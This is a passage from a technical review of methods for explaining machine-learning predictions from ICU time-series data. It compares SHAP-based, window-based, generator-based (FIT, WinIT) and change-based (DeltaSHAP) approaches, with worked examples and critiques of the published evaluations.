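In *Explainable machine learning for predicting ICU mortality in myocardial infarction patients*, Mesinovic, Watkinson and Zhu (2025) predict death after a heart attack by reducing each signal to its mean and its standard deviation, which measures how widely the values spread. For predictions six hours ahead, boosted trees using these columns had an AUROC of 0.920, compared with 0.891 and 0.886 for two recurrent networks. With only fixed facts about the patient, the trees reached 0.801. A version using just the eight most important columns scored 0.862 on held-out patients from the original database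 and 0.800 on patients from MIMIC-IV, a database from a Boston hospital.

Mesinovic and colleagues repeated the analysis for 12, 18 and 24 hours ahead and compared the SHAP rankings. Blood glucose, for instance, became more important as death approached. They present this as an explanation that evolves over time. But each ranking comes from a model fitted to a different window, so a change in rank could reflect differences between the models as well as changes in the patients. The windows also count back from the moment of death, which clinicians don't know in advance.

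*Intelligent Prediction Platform for Sepsis Risk Based on Real-Time Dynamic Temporal Features* (2025) comes closer to continuous monitoring. It computes the mean, standard deviation and last value of each of eight signals over the last three hours, which makes 24 columns. The best model, another ensemble of small trees, had an AUROC of 0.76 on 224 test patients. The paper uses SHAP to explain each prediction.

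The paper explains one prediction in detail. Variation in the systolic pressure (the peak pressure of each heartbeat) contributed most to the patient's predicted risk. A mean breathing rate of 3.667 per minute also raised the risk, and the paper treats slow breathing as compatible with sepsis. But sepsis usually makes people breathe faster, and the mean is a third of the last recorded rate, which was 11. This would happen if the other two hourly values were zeros, perhaps because they were missing. The last systolic pressure is also wrong, though this may be only a misprint. It is given as 15 next to a diastolic pressure of 75, and systolic pressure is by definition the higher of the two. A nurse looking at a plot of the three breathing rates would probably have spotted the zeros, but averaging hides them, and SHAP scores the average like any other feature.

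### What the columns leave out

A mean and a standard deviation do not depend on the order of the readings, so the heart attack model cannot distinguish a rising lactate from a falling one unless another column shows the direction. Adding the last value, as the sepsis platform does, helps, and so does adding a slope. But the slope comes from fitting a straight line, so a pressure that dipped and recovered can have the same slope as one that stayed constant.

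*Explainable Machine Learning for Prediction of Future High-Severity States* (Akpolat and Çelik, 2026) is one of the few papers to compare single summaries directly with the full sequence. It used the first ten severity scores of 844 ICU patients on intravenous feeding to predict whether their last score would be 20 or higher. The most recent of the ten scores alone gave an AUROC of 0.553 and the slope alone gave 0.539, both close to guessing. Boosted trees with all ten scores as columns, plus several summaries of their course, reached 0.921. The gap is suspiciously large, because a patient's latest score would normally be a good predictor of the next one. The data also come from one institution, and the predictors and the outcome are the same score. Still, the result is a reason not to assume that the last value and the slope contain most of the predictive information.

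Overlapping summaries cause a different problem, because they divide one signal's credit among several columns. *Using Explainable Machine Learning to Improve Intensive Care Unit Alarm Systems* (González-Nóvoa, Busto and colleagues, 2021) turned the first 24 hours of 33 variables into 129 columns, mostly maximum, minimum, mean and standard deviation. For patients aged 18 to 45, the two most important columns were the maximum and mean of the movement part of the coma scale. For those aged 45 to 65, they were its mean and standard deviation. In both groups, the top two columns therefore came from the same bedside test. A signal whose credit is spread over four columns may also rank below a less important signal that has only one.

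Grouping the columns by signal, as in Prescience, solves this but discards detail. The reader can no longer tell whether the last few seconds or the last few minutes mattered. Opposing effects within a signal can also cancel out. In the sepsis example, variation in systolic pressure raised the risk while the last systolic value lowered it, and a single score for systolic pressure would have hidden both effects.

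Someone also has to choose the time windows before training. *Explainable Artificial Intelligence Warning Model Using an Ensemble Approach* (Kim, Koo and colleagues, 2023) predicts cardiac arrest from five summaries of each vital sign over windows of 4, 6, 12 and 24 hours. A drop in blood pressure three hours ago lies inside all four windows, so credit for the drop can spread over as many as 20 columns, none of which shows when it happened. The model's AUROC was 0.86, and 0.74 in a second database.

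Fixed windows can also make a column change abruptly when an old reading drops out. Suppose blood pressure dips to 50 for five minutes at 02:05 and one column holds the minimum over six hours. The column stays at 50 until shortly after 08:05 and then jumps back up, so the risk and its explanation may change although nothing has happened to the patient. Prescience's fading averages avoid this jump, but someone still has to choose their half-lives, and there is little evidence to guide that choice. Yadav and Subbian note that nobody has determined how long the changes leading to circulatory failure last.

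### Flattening: every reading becomes a column

Flattening removes the need to choose summaries, because the table contains everything the model received. But the table becomes very large. Yadav and Subbian's grid becomes 465,696 columns for one patient, and they consider it problematic to remove or shuffle readings one at a time on a grid that dense. Even if each run of the model took a millisecond, testing every reading would take almost eight minutes, and the next prediction would be due by then. Running tests in parallel would shorten the wait but would not solve the problem of autocorrelation.

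Coarser time steps make the table manageable. *Feature Explanations in Recurrent Neural Networks for Predicting Risk of Mortality* (Na Pattalung, Ingviya and Chaichulee, 2021) applied SHAP to recurrent networks that predict death in the ICU from 48 hours of data. The networks used 7 vital signs every hour and 16 laboratory values every eight hours, which made only 432 inputs per patient. The best network had an AUROC of 0.87 on MIMIC-III, 0.88 on MIMIC-IV and 0.91 on eICU.

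Their charts give every variable a score at every time step, so a reader can see which variables mattered and when. For one patient with a predicted risk of 0.86, the chart highlighted laboratory changes 40 hours before death, a rise in glucose 16 hours before, and a faster heart rate with falling oxygen and blood pressure four hours before. Across all patients, the last hours had the most influence. A single patient's scores could differ greatly from the average. Creatinine, a marker of kidney function, was among the least important laboratory values overall but mattered a great deal for another patient.

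These charts are closer to what bedside staff need than a list of summaries, but they rest on doubtful assumptions. Na Pattalung and colleagues explain that SHAP for deep networks assumes independent inputs and a linear model. Neither assumption holds here, because hourly vital signs are autocorrelated and a recurrent network is not linear. Variables that nobody measured received the value −1, so a score for a creatinine of −1 is a score for a missing test, and a reader would need to know this to interpret it.

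### Six methods on a table and on signals

Nayebi and colleagues compared six explanation methods on two models from the same research programme on brain injury. The first was a support vector machine, a classifier that looks for the boundary that best separates two groups. It predicted recovery after six months from a table of daily averages for 900 patients. The second was a recurrent network that used signals from 16 patients with a pressure sensor inside the skull. The researchers kept nine variables and cut the recordings into 2,880 two-hour windows. The network predicted whether the pressure in the skull would exceed 22 mmHg for at least 15 minutes during the next hour. To apply SHAP and LIME to this network, the researchers flattened each window.

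| Method | Table model | Signal model |
|---|---|---|
| SHAP | yes | yes |
| LIME | yes | yes |
| Anchors | yes | no |
| Counterfactual example | yes | no |
| Partial dependence | yes | no |
| Similar examples (ExMatchina) | no | yes |

They ruled out partial dependence for the signals because neighbouring time steps are highly dependent on each other. They could not use ExMatchina for the table because it needs access to the internals of a neural network.

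On the tabular data, SHAP and LIME largely agreed. For a patient wrongly predicted to do badly, seven of SHAP's eight most important variables were also among LIME's. Anchors produced four conditions, only one of which involved a variable on those lists. The counterfactual search changed almost every variable, so Nayebi and colleagues showed only the larger changes.

SHAP and LIME disagreed about which time steps in the signals mattered. For cerebral perfusion pressure (arterial pressure minus the pressure inside the skull), SHAP gave almost all the credit to the last 12 time steps, while LIME gave a significant share to every step. Nayebi and colleagues had reduced the recordings to one value per second. If the network received them at that rate, SHAP was crediting the final 12 seconds of a two-hour window. No correct answer was known, so the difference does not show which method was right.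 Nayebi and colleagues suspect that LIME spread its scores partly because they had not limited the number of inputs it could use.

ExMatchina explains a prediction by finding training cases that the network processes in a similar way. It takes the outputs $h(x)$ of a late layer of the network and looks for the windows $x'$ with the highest cosine similarity,

$$\frac{h(x)\cdot h(x')}{\lVert h(x)\rVert\,\lVert h(x')\rVert}.$$

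For a window in which the pressure in the skull stayed around 21 with a high peak in the middle, the method returned one window around 20 with a peak at the end and another that swung between 15 and 30. The network's predictions for all three were similar, but Nayebi and colleagues could see little resemblance between the curves. They rated this method the hardest to learn from. The matches may well have been faithful to the network, but a reader cannot tell from them which property the three windows share.

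Overall, they preferred SHAP, calling it the most stable method and the one with the highest fidelity. Their evidence for fidelity was that SHAP's scores added up to the model's output of 0.6 for the patient in the table, while LIME's added up to 0.44. But SHAP's scores add up to the output by construction, and countless wrong divisions of the credit would also total 0.6. They judged stability informally, noting that Anchors gave different answers when they reran it and that the counterfactual changed with its settings, but they reported no numerical measure. They were also testing whether a method gives the same explanation twice for the same input, not whether it has temporal stability. The signal results are especially uncertain because windows from one patient resemble each other, so 2,880 windows from 16 patients carry far less information than 2,880 patients would.

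Nayebi and colleagues could see clearly from SHAP that the last time steps of the heart rate mattered, but acknowledged that they could not tell whether this was because the rate was falling or because it was still high.

A small calculation shows how this can happen. Take the invented patient whose arterial pressure was 71 at 02:00 and 64 at 02:10, and suppose that the average pressure is 71 at both times. A "level" model adds two points of risk for every mmHg that the current pressure lies below 71. A "trend" model adds two points for every mmHg that the pressure has fallen in ten minutes. When a model is linear and SHAP treats the inputs as independent, an input's Shapley value is its coefficient multiplied by its distance from the average:

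| Model | Score for 02:00 | Score for 02:10 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Level | 0 × (71 − 71) = 0 | −2 × (64 − 71) = 14 | 14 |
| Trend | 2 × (71 − 71) = 0 | −2 × (64 − 71) = 14 | 14 |

The explanations are identical, although one model responds to the pressure's level and the other to its fall. If the pressure stays at 64 for another ten minutes, the level model still adds 14 points and the trend model adds none. With a prepared column for the fall over ten minutes, the trend model's explanation could credit the fall directly. WindowSHAP, a later method, gives credit to whole stretches of time in an attempt to avoid both prepared summaries and isolated readings.

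## Second view: give credit to stretches of time

The second view is that explanations should use runs of readings as their unit, much as a nurse handing over a patient might say that the blood pressure has been low since two o'clock. A *time window* is a run of consecutive time steps that a method treats as one unit, so all its readings enter or leave the calculation together.

One reason to give credit to windows of time is autocorrelation. Neighboring readings are similar, so hiding a whole hour of pressure readings removes far more information than hiding one. Windows also shorten the calculation, because a five-day record of 62 hourly variables contains 7,440 readings but only 744 ten-hour windows.

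### Adding up scores afterwards gives a different answer

Scoring every reading and adding up the scores within each hour gives the same result as scoring the hour as one unit if the model is linear and its inputs are independent, but not for most other models.

Suppose an alert fires only if blood pressure is low at both 02:00 and 02:05 and lactate is high. In each ordering used in the Shapley calculation, the unit added last completes the condition and gets all the credit. If the three readings are separate units, each comes last in a third of the orderings and gets a third of the credit. If the two pressure readings are grouped into one window, the window and the lactate reading each get half.

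| Units in the calculation | Credit for pressure | Credit for lactate |
|---|---|---|
| Three separate readings | 1/3 + 1/3 = 2/3 | 1/3 |
| One pressure window and one lactate reading | 1/2 | 1/2 |

Suppose the monitor now stores a pressure every minute, and the alert requires all six values from 02:00 to 02:05 to be low. If each reading is scored separately, pressure gets 6/7 of the credit and lactate gets 1/7. Finer sampling has inflated the credit for pressure, since the patient is the same and the rule has hardly changed.

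The effect reverses if the readings can substitute for each other. If the alert needs a high lactate and at least one low pressure, lactate gets the credit in every order except those where it comes first. Pressure's share is 1/3 with two readings and 1/7 with six. Scoring by window gives pressure 1/2 either way. Forward filling does not solve the problem. It gives every variable the same number of cells on the grid, but the split depends on how many cells of each variable the model relies on.

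In *Explainable deep-learning models to predict diaphragmatic dysfunction and cognitive stress*, Wang, Bai and Jin (2026) trained a recurrent network on ventilated ICU patients, using vital signs, ventilator settings and drug doses on a five-minute grid, together with ultrasound videos of the diaphragm. They computed SHAP values for the finished model and only then aggregated them over predefined sliding windows to make heatmaps of when each variable contributed. The heatmaps are easy to read, but a dark patch for a ventilator setting may partly reflect how many of its readings the network combined. Recomputing the SHAP values for a few patients, with each whole window treated as one unit, would show how large this effect is.

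### WindowSHAP

Nayebi, Tipirneni and colleagues, who had compared six explanation methods on brain injury data, built windows into the Shapley calculation in *WindowSHAP* (2023). They cut each variable's signal into windows and score each window with the usual Shapley formula, treating it as a single input. To chart a value for every time step, the program divides a window's score equally among its steps. This equal division is only a convention. If a 20-hour window scores ten points, each hour gets half a point, even if a single hour was responsible.

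The simplest version uses fixed windows of equal length. An event that falls on a boundary has its credit split between two windows.

The sliding version reduces this problem by moving one window along the record a few steps at a time. At each position, each variable has only two units, the readings inside the window and the readings outside it. A time step's final score is the average of its scores from the windows that contain it. Because each position is calculated separately, the final scores are not guaranteed to add up to the prediction.

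The adaptive version, which Nayebi and colleagues call dynamic, starts with each variable's entire record as one window. It halves every window whose score exceeds a threshold $\delta$, then recalculates all the scores. It stops when no score exceeds the threshold or when it reaches a maximum number of windows, so the explanation becomes detailed only where scores are high. But splitting windows brings back the counting problem. In the alert example, the pressure window starts with a score of 1/2. With a threshold of 0.4, the program would split it into its two readings, and the total for pressure would rise to 2/3 just because of the split.

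The tests used three recurrent networks. One predicted recovery after brain injury from 120 hourly steps, another predicted raised pressure in the skull from 360 ten-second steps, and the third predicted death within the next 48 hours from two days of MIMIC-III data. For 50 test cases from each dataset, the researchers altered the readings that an explanation ranked highest and measured how much the network's error grew. They judged an explanation better if the error grew more.

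On the skull-pressure data, WindowSHAP's rankings raised the error more than twice as much as those of Kernel SHAP or TimeSHAP, an earlier method for sequences. On the hourly brain injury data, WindowSHAP and TimeSHAP were about equal, and both beat Kernel SHAP. On MIMIC-III, Kernel SHAP did slightly better in the test that replaced whole runs of readings with an average, where one would expect windows to help most. The researchers also tuned WindowSHAP's window lengths and thresholds on each dataset. Kernel SHAP had no such settings, so the comparison probably favours WindowSHAP a little.

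The savings in computing time are clearer. On the hourly brain injury data, Kernel SHAP needed about 90 gigabytes of memory, and merging ten neighbouring hours cut the processor time by 80 percent. The program still has to sample combinations of windows, since even 744 windows have $2^{744}$ combinations.

For one MIMIC-III patient, Kernel SHAP gave scattered positive and negative scores to individual heart rates. The adaptive version divided the same signal into two halves, with the earlier half counting towards survival and the later half, when the heart was beating faster, counting towards death. Nayebi and colleagues suggest that neighbouring scores of opposite sign often cancel out within a window. They see this as a benefit because they consider such a window unimportant.

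The earlier example of a level model and a trend model partly supports this view. The patient's pressure fell from 71 to 64 by 02:10 and then stayed at 64. At 02:20, the trend model's two readings have large scores, −14 and +14 points, even though the fall is over. A window containing both readings scores 0 for the trend model and 14 for the level model, so it distinguishes the two models. At 02:10, however, the window scores 14 for both. A window score can show that the last ten minutes of pressure mattered, but not whether the model responded to the level or the fall.

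### TimeSHAP and the distant past

*TimeSHAP* (Bento, Saleiro and colleagues, 2020) divides time less evenly. It explains a recurrent network used for bank fraud, whose input is a customer's sequence of logins, payments and changes to account settings. TimeSHAP alters the whole sequence. Some earlier methods for explaining recurrent networks, including one for ICU mortality, froze the network's internal state and altered only the latest input, which necessarily gave the latest event all the credit.

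It produces scores at three levels. For an event score, it replaces everything recorded at one step with average values. For a feature score, it replaces one variable throughout the sequence. It can also score single readings, though there are usually too many of them to score separately.

A long history also has too many events, so TimeSHAP first merges the old ones:

1. Split the sequence into an older and a newer part, with only the latest event in the newer part.
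2. Treat the two parts as two players and compute their exact Shapley values, which takes four runs of the model.
3. If the older part's score is smaller in size than a tolerance $\eta$, merge everything in it into one unit. Otherwise, move the split back by one event and repeat.

With a tolerance of 0.025, the median sequence shrank from about 139 events to 14 units. The share of sequences short enough for an exact calculation rose from 10 to 58 percent. Scores also varied less between repeated runs on the same sequence. Their standard deviation over ten runs fell from 1.71 to 0.98 times their mean, so the typical variation was still about as large as the score.

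To score single readings, TimeSHAP first finds the important events and features, which are those whose own scores exceed another threshold. It scores a reading individually only if both its event and its feature are important, and it groups the other readings. In Bento and colleagues' example, there are 60 events and 10 features. If the first 53 events form one group, and two events and three features are important, the calculation has 13 units instead of 600.

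In the fraud data, the latest event contributed 41 percent of the model's score on average, and earlier events contributed the other 59 percent. In one case with 286 events and a score of 0.84, the payment under review contributed almost nothing. Most of the score came from earlier events, including 0.48 from a change of account settings four events before the payment. Freezing the model's internal state would have hidden all of these earlier contributions.

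The grouping is less clearly suited to intensive care. Nayebi and colleagues object that TimeSHAP assumes the earliest steps matter least. But when a patient's kidneys are failing, the creatinine at admission may be needed to interpret all the later values. TimeSHAP does check the older part's score before merging it, though two large effects in opposite directions could make that score small. It also merges only from the beginning, so an uneventful stretch in the middle of a stay remains in separate pieces.

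Bento and colleagues' method explains one prediction per sequence. *Explainable Artificial Intelligence Techniques for Irregular Temporal Classification of Multidrug Resistance Acquisition* (2024) adapts it to ICU patients who may acquire resistant bacteria. The adapted version, IT-SHAP, explains the prediction at every time step, which is necessary for rolling predictions.

### FIT: which new reading explains the shift

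The methods so far fill hidden readings with averages, and none of them uses the model's earlier prediction. Tonekaboni, Campbell and colleagues (2020), in *What went wrong and when?*, proposed FIT (Feature Importance in Time), which addresses both points. It compares the predictions before and after the latest readings arrive and estimates how much of the change a single new reading can account for.

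To measure the shift, FIT uses the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution lies from another. For a yes-or-no outcome with risks $p$ and $q$ it is

$$D(p\,\|\,q) = p\ln\frac{p}{q} + (1-p)\ln\frac{1-p}{1-q},$$

which is zero when the risks are equal. Let $p_t$ be the current risk, $p_{t-1}$ the previous one, and $p_{t\mid d}$ the risk when the model knows the whole past but only one new reading, that of variable $d$. The importance of that reading is

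$$I(d,t) = D(p_t\,\|\,p_{t-1}) - D(p_t\,\|\,p_{t\mid d}).$$

The first term is the entire shift, and the second is the part that the reading leaves unexplained. Suppose the risk rises from 10 to 40 percent in one step, a shift of 0.311. With invented values for the other risks, the scores would be:

| Only new reading that the model sees | Risk | Shift left unexplained | FIT score |
|---|---|---|---|
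| Arterial pressure | 30% | 0.023 | 0.289 |
| Lactate | 12% | 0.252 | 0.059 |
| Heart rate | 8% | 0.387 | −0.076 |

Pressure alone reproduces most of the change. Heart rate has a negative score because this reading by itself moves the prediction further from its final value. It also lowers the predicted risk here, but the sign does not measure that. If the risk had dropped from 40 to 10 percent and pressure explained the drop, pressure would still score positively.

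To calculate $p_{t\mid d}$, the model still needs values for the other new readings. FIT gets them from a generator, a second neural network that learns how patients' readings usually continue. The generator uses the record up to the previous step and the one known reading to draw plausible values for the rest. FIT runs the model on several such draws and averages the risks. If a patient's blood pressure has just collapsed, the generator will therefore tend to draw a heart rate consistent with the collapse, whereas a method that fills in averages would insert a healthy one.

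In an artificial task with two hidden states, a different signal determines the outcome in each state. The AUPRC, which is higher here when a method ranks the truly important readings above the others, was 0.171 for FIT and at most 0.041 for the other methods. On MIMIC-III, Tonekaboni and colleagues took patients whose predicted risk of death had changed greatly and removed the effect of the 50 most important readings. The model's AUROC fell by 0.133 with FIT's ranking and by 0.095 with the next best. FIT did worse than a variant of SHAP when the model predicted treatments such as ventilation, with a drop of 0.050 compared with 0.072.

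FIT scores a reading only at the step when it arrives. If pressure drops at midnight and the model raises the risk at 02:00, the drop gets no credit at midnight because the prediction has not yet changed. It gets none at 02:00 either, because FIT can then credit only new readings. Tonekaboni and colleagues left such delayed effects for later work.

### WinIT: subtract one window from another

Leung, Rooke and colleagues (2021), in *Temporal Dependencies in Feature Importance for Time Series Prediction*, took up the delay problem. Their method, WinIT, also uses a generator, but it hides a whole stretch of one variable. Let $i(a\ldots b)$ be the change in the prediction at time $b$ when the program hides that variable's readings from time $a$ to time $b$. The importance of the single reading at $a$ for the prediction at $b$ is then the difference between two windows:

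$$I(a,b) = i(a\ldots b) - i(a{+}1\ldots b).$$

For the latest reading, $a=b$, the score is simply $i(b\ldots b)$.

Take an invented patient with hourly readings. The arterial pressure is 72 at 23:00, drops to 58 at midnight and stays there, and the alert sounds at 02:00. The program hides longer and longer stretches of pressure and records the change in the risk at 02:00:

| Hidden pressures | What the generator fills in | Change in risk (points) | Reading at the start of the stretch | Its score |
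|---|---|---|---|---|
| 02:00 | about 58 | 1 | 02:00 | 1 |
| 01:00–02:00 | about 58 | 3 | 01:00 | 3 − 1 = 2 |
| 00:00–02:00 | about 72 | 25 | 00:00 | 25 − 3 = 22 |
| 23:00–02:00 | about 72 | 26 | 23:00 | 26 − 25 = 1 |

As long as the low pressure at midnight stays in the record, the generator continues with low pressures and the risk barely changes. Once midnight is hidden too, the generator continues from 72 and the risk falls. The subtraction therefore assigns the credit to the time of the drop, two hours before the alert. Hiding midnight alone would have shown little, because the low pressures at 01:00 and 02:00 would still be in the record. The four scores also add up to 26 points, the effect of hiding the whole stretch.

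This is close to what a nurse wants to know, but it is not always faithful to the model. If a model used only the current pressure, WinIT would still give most of the credit to midnight, because the later values follow predictably from that one. The same conflict arose with the two copies of a lactate result, where averaging over matching patients credited a cell that the model never used. WinIT in effect shows when new information arrived, and a reader could easily take this to mean that the model uses the midnight value.

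Leung and colleagues tested WinIT on artificial data with known answers. In the "spike" simulation, each case has three signals and 80 time steps. The outcome switches on as soon as the first signal shows a spike, so exactly one of the 240 readings is important. In the delayed version, the outcome switches on two steps later. The "state" simulation is Tonekaboni and colleagues' earlier task with two hidden states. The table gives the AUPRC for WinIT, FIT and two methods that do not use windows, DeepLIFT and Dynamask. DeepLIFT traces the difference from a neutral input back through the network. Dynamask, by Crabbé and van der Schaar, fits a mask to each patient's data.

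| Method | Spike | Delayed spike | State |
|---|---|---|---|
| FIT | 0.803 | 0.002 | 0.230 |
| Dynamask | 0.503 | 0.502 | 0.278 |
| DeepLIFT | 0.887 | 0.883 | 0.022 |
| WinIT | 1.000 | 0.996 | 0.260 |

With a delay of two steps, FIT ranked the decisive reading about 168th out of 240 on average, which is worse than guessing. WinIT was almost perfect with and without the delay. DeepLIFT also found the delayed cause, although it was not designed for signals, so a method does not need windows to do this. But DeepLIFT failed on the state simulation, where the cause is harder to separate from what follows.

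Dynamask's narrow lead over WinIT on that simulation is doubtful. Nearly all its mask values are 0 or 1, so many readings are tied, and its score depends on how one draws the curve through the ties. A stricter calculation lowers Dynamask's score from 0.278 to 0.038 but leaves WinIT's at 0.260.

In these tests, WinIT scores a reading by averaging its importance for the prediction at the same step and the next several predictions, up to $N$ predictions in all. This average is incomplete when an alert sounds because it depends on predictions the model has not yet made. At the bedside, one would have to use the separate scores $I(a,b)$ for the current prediction.

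### TempShap returns to single readings

The latest method, from Zhao, Chelnokova and colleagues' *TempShap* (2026), computes a Shapley value for every reading instead of grouping readings together. They argued that grouping hides when an input matters, which a time-based explanation should show. The method uses sampling to limit the computation. It hides all the readings, restores them one at a time in random order and records how the model's error changes at each step. It then repeats this in the reverse order. One pass yields a contribution for every reading.

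In one test with eight variables and 24 time steps, an artificial target depended on one variable around step 9 and another around step 17. TempShap placed the two effects at steps 9.4 and 16.4 and took half a second. WindowSHAP took 0.2 seconds but could not distinguish the two variables. The comparison is somewhat unfair to WindowSHAP, because the version tested grouped all variables into shared blocks of time, whereas the original gives each variable its own windows.

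In the same paper, Zhao and colleagues compared two choices of unit on a pair of variables that were nearly identical copies of one signal. They measured how much the error grew without the pair. The scores of the pair's single readings added up to 104 percent of that increase, but when each variable's whole history was one unit, the pair got 347 percent. The researchers note that the two calculations consider different combinations of inputs, and that hiding a whole history while its near-copy remains creates very unrealistic inputs. So large windows have their own problem when the program fills them with averages.

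Realistic replacements did not clearly favour TempShap either. Zhao and colleagues deleted readings in order of importance, as ranked by TempShap and by PAX-TS, a simpler method that alters readings locally, and compared the damage to the model's predictions. TempShap's ranking did better in 24 of 27 runs when averages replaced the deleted readings, but in only 3 when the replacements were estimated from the remaining readings.

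TempShap is also far from ready for the ICU. Zhao and colleagues tested it on forecasts of weather, transformer temperature and exchange rates, with at most 336 readings per forecast. One pass over Yadav and Subbian's five-minute grid would take 465,697 runs of the model. The standard version explains the model's error, so it can be used only once the actual outcome is known. Another version explains the prediction itself and gave similar timings, but the main results don't use it.

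### What the windows cost

Someone has to choose the window length, and the best choice varies widely between datasets. For fixed windows, Nayebi and colleagues searched over lengths and settled on 20 hours for the brain injury records, 5 hours for MIMIC-III and 140 seconds for the skull-pressure signals. Within a dataset, every variable gets the same length, although blood pressure can collapse in minutes and creatinine takes days to rise. The adaptive version avoids a fixed length but needs a threshold, and Nayebi and colleagues concede that no single threshold suits all patients. Because the scores have to add up to the prediction, a patient with a low risk may have no window that exceeds the threshold.

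WinIT's limit $N$ is easier to set, because setting it too high does little harm. In the delayed simulation, accuracy rose until $N$ reached three, just enough to cover the delay, and then levelled off, though running time grows in proportion to $N$. Choosing $N$ still requires knowing roughly how long delays can be, which nobody has established for circulatory failure. To cover two hours on a five-minute grid, $N$ would have to be at least 25, and the generator would have to generate two hours of plausible blood pressure values.

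FIT and WinIT both depend on that generator, which a hospital would have to train and check in addition to the prediction model. If the generator has not learned well how pressures develop, the scores will be wrong even when the program computes them correctly. WinIT's generator also uses only the record from before the hidden stretch, while the model still receives the rest of the real record for those hours. The generator may fill in two hours of normal pressure when the real record shows that staff started noradrenaline. The combined record then describes an implausible patient, as it can with the table methods, though the problem is milder here.

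WinIT and FIT do not show whether a stretch of pressure raised or lowered the risk, which is a more immediate problem for bedside staff. WindowSHAP and TimeSHAP show this with positive and negative scores. WinIT measures only the size of the change in the prediction, and its occasional negative scores mean that hiding a longer stretch changed the prediction less than hiding a shorter one. For a single risk, WinIT's formula could keep the sign of the difference, but the published score discards it. FIT's signs do not indicate direction either. A nurse told that the midnight pressure was important would still have to work out whether it had improved or worsened the patient's outlook.

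## Third view: explain why the risk changed

The third view is that an explanation should account for the change in risk since an earlier prediction. A nurse who already knows that a patient is very ill learns little from an explanation of why the risk is high, and a patient with a 40 percent risk may be recovering or deteriorating. In a hypothetical case from *Delta-XAI* (Kim, Mun and colleagues, 2025), a patient's risk rises from 10 to 90 percent and then falls to 70. The doctor wants to know what has improved, but an ordinary explanation of the 70 percent risk may mislead by still highlighting the readings that drove the risk up.

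*Explaining an increase in predicted risk for clinical alerts* (Hardt, Rajkomar and colleagues, 2019) describes a real patient with suspected sepsis whose predicted risk of death rose from 62.3 to 86.2 percent. One method selected values by how strongly they are associated with death across all patients. It picked out a temperature of 39.3 °C, a low urine output and an oxygen level of 100 percent, but the temperature and urine output had already been abnormal, and the oxygen level had not changed. Another method compared the new values with the patient's own earlier ones and picked out the low urine output and falls in mean blood pressure from 95 to 74 and diastolic pressure from 72 to 55. Neither new pressure was alarming in itself, but for this patient the fall needed urgent attention.

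### How DeltaSHAP divides a change

DeltaSHAP, published in July 2025, is meant to meet three needs that Kim and colleagues see at the bedside. The explanation should cover the change in risk, show whether each reading raised or lowered it, and be ready almost at once. FIT and WinIT fail on the second count. DeltaSHAP applies the Shapley calculation to the newest time step only:

1. Run the model on the current window of $W$ steps.
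2. Replace every new reading with the last known value of the same variable and run the model again. The difference between the two risks is the amount to explain,
$$\Delta = f(X_{T-W+1:T}) - f(X_{T-W+1:T}\setminus X_T),$$
where $X_T$ stands for the newest readings and the backslash means "without".
3. Put the new readings back one at a time, in random order, and record how much the risk changes at each step.
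4. Do this for 25 random orders and average the changes for each reading, which gives $\hat\phi_j$ for reading $j$.
5. Rescale the averages so that they add up to the difference:
$$\phi_j = \hat\phi_j\,\frac{\Delta}{\sum_k \hat\phi_k}.$$

Suppose three readings arrive at 02:15. Arterial pressure has fallen from 64 to 60, heart rate has risen from 104 to 112, and a new lactate result is 1.2 instead of 1.8. With invented risks, the model's output for each combination might be:

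| New readings that the model receives | Risk |
|---|---|
| none (last known values throughout) | 20% |
| pressure | 32% |
| heart rate | 24% |
| lactate | 16% |
| pressure and heart rate | 42% |
| pressure and lactate | 26% |
| heart rate and lactate | 22% |
| all three | 35% |

If we update pressure first, then heart rate, then lactate, the risk goes from 20 percent to 32, 42 and finally 35, in steps of +12, +10 and −7 points. Averaged over all six possible orders, the contributions are +13 points for pressure, +7 for heart rate and −5 for lactate, which add up to the 15-point rise from 20 to 35 percent. The nurse can see that the change in pressure raised the risk the most and that the lactate result lowered it.

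Kim and colleagues present the rescaling as a correction for sampling error. In exact arithmetic it changes nothing, because the steps in each order already add up to $\Delta$.

Replacing a reading with the last known value matters much more. If a new pressure reading is the same as the previous one, the replacement leaves the input unchanged and the reading's score is zero, so a pressure that has been low for hours doesn't reappear as a cause every five minutes. The filled-in values are also fairly realistic, and hospitals don't have to train a generator to produce them. If the model also receives a grid that marks real measurements, the method must specify whether to delete the mark along with the reading. If the mark stays, the score leaves out any effect of the test having been ordered.

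### Results on deterioration and sepsis

Kim and colleagues tested DeltaSHAP on two LSTM networks. One used MIMIC-III to predict decompensation, which in this benchmark means death within 24 hours. The other used PhysioNet 2019 to predict sepsis within 12 hours. For each prediction, they ranked the newest readings by the size of their scores, replaced the top quarter one after another with the last known values, and recorded how the risk changed.

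The main measure adds up the size of each change in risk as readings are removed. *TIMING* introduced it because a plain before-and-after comparison lets opposite effects cancel. In the example above, removing pressure, heart rate and lactate in turn takes the risk from 35 to 22, to 16 and back up to 20. These changes add up to 23 points, although the risk ends only 15 points below where it started. Kim and colleagues average the running totals, so a ranking scores better if it puts the most influential readings first. Their other measures record the effect of removing the lowest-ranked readings, which should be small, or how much the model's accuracy falls. All values in the table are multiplied by 10,000.

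| Test | DeltaSHAP | Best other method |
|---|---|---|
| MIMIC-III, change after removing top readings (higher is better) | 22.59 | 13.95 (DeepLIFT) |
| MIMIC-III, change after removing bottom readings (lower is better) | 3.04 | 14.14 (replacing single readings) |
| MIMIC-III, loss of AUROC after removing top readings (higher is better) | 395 | 408 (FIT) |
| Sepsis, change after removing top readings (higher is better) | 3.68 | 3.27 (replacing single readings with training data) |
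| Sepsis, loss of AUPRC after removing top readings (higher is better) | 22.5 | 24.2 (replacing single readings with training data; FIT level with it) |

The lead on the main measure is large in relative terms, but a score of 22.59 is a change in risk of only 0.23 percentage points, compared with 0.14 for DeepLIFT. Most predictions probably change very little from one hour to the next, so the average gives little information about the rare large jumps that staff would want explained.

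The test also favors DeltaSHAP. It removes only the newest readings, which are the only ones DeltaSHAP scores, so WinIT gets no credit for finding a cause two hours earlier. It also replaces them with the last known values, just as DeltaSHAP does. When Kim and colleagues made DeltaSHAP fill with zeros instead, its main score fell from 22.58 to 8.49, below most of the competing methods. Using one random order instead of averaging over 25 lowered the score only to 22.14. Nearly all of the advantage therefore comes from the choice of replacement value. A fairer test would give the other methods the same replacement values.

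None of these measures checks the direction of the scores, because the test ranks readings only by the size of their scores. The evidence for direction comes from example patients. A fall in oxygen saturation from 92 to 60 percent raised the predicted risk, and a rise from 60 to 98 percent lowered it. Doctors would expect both changes, so the examples suggest that the scores are plausible.

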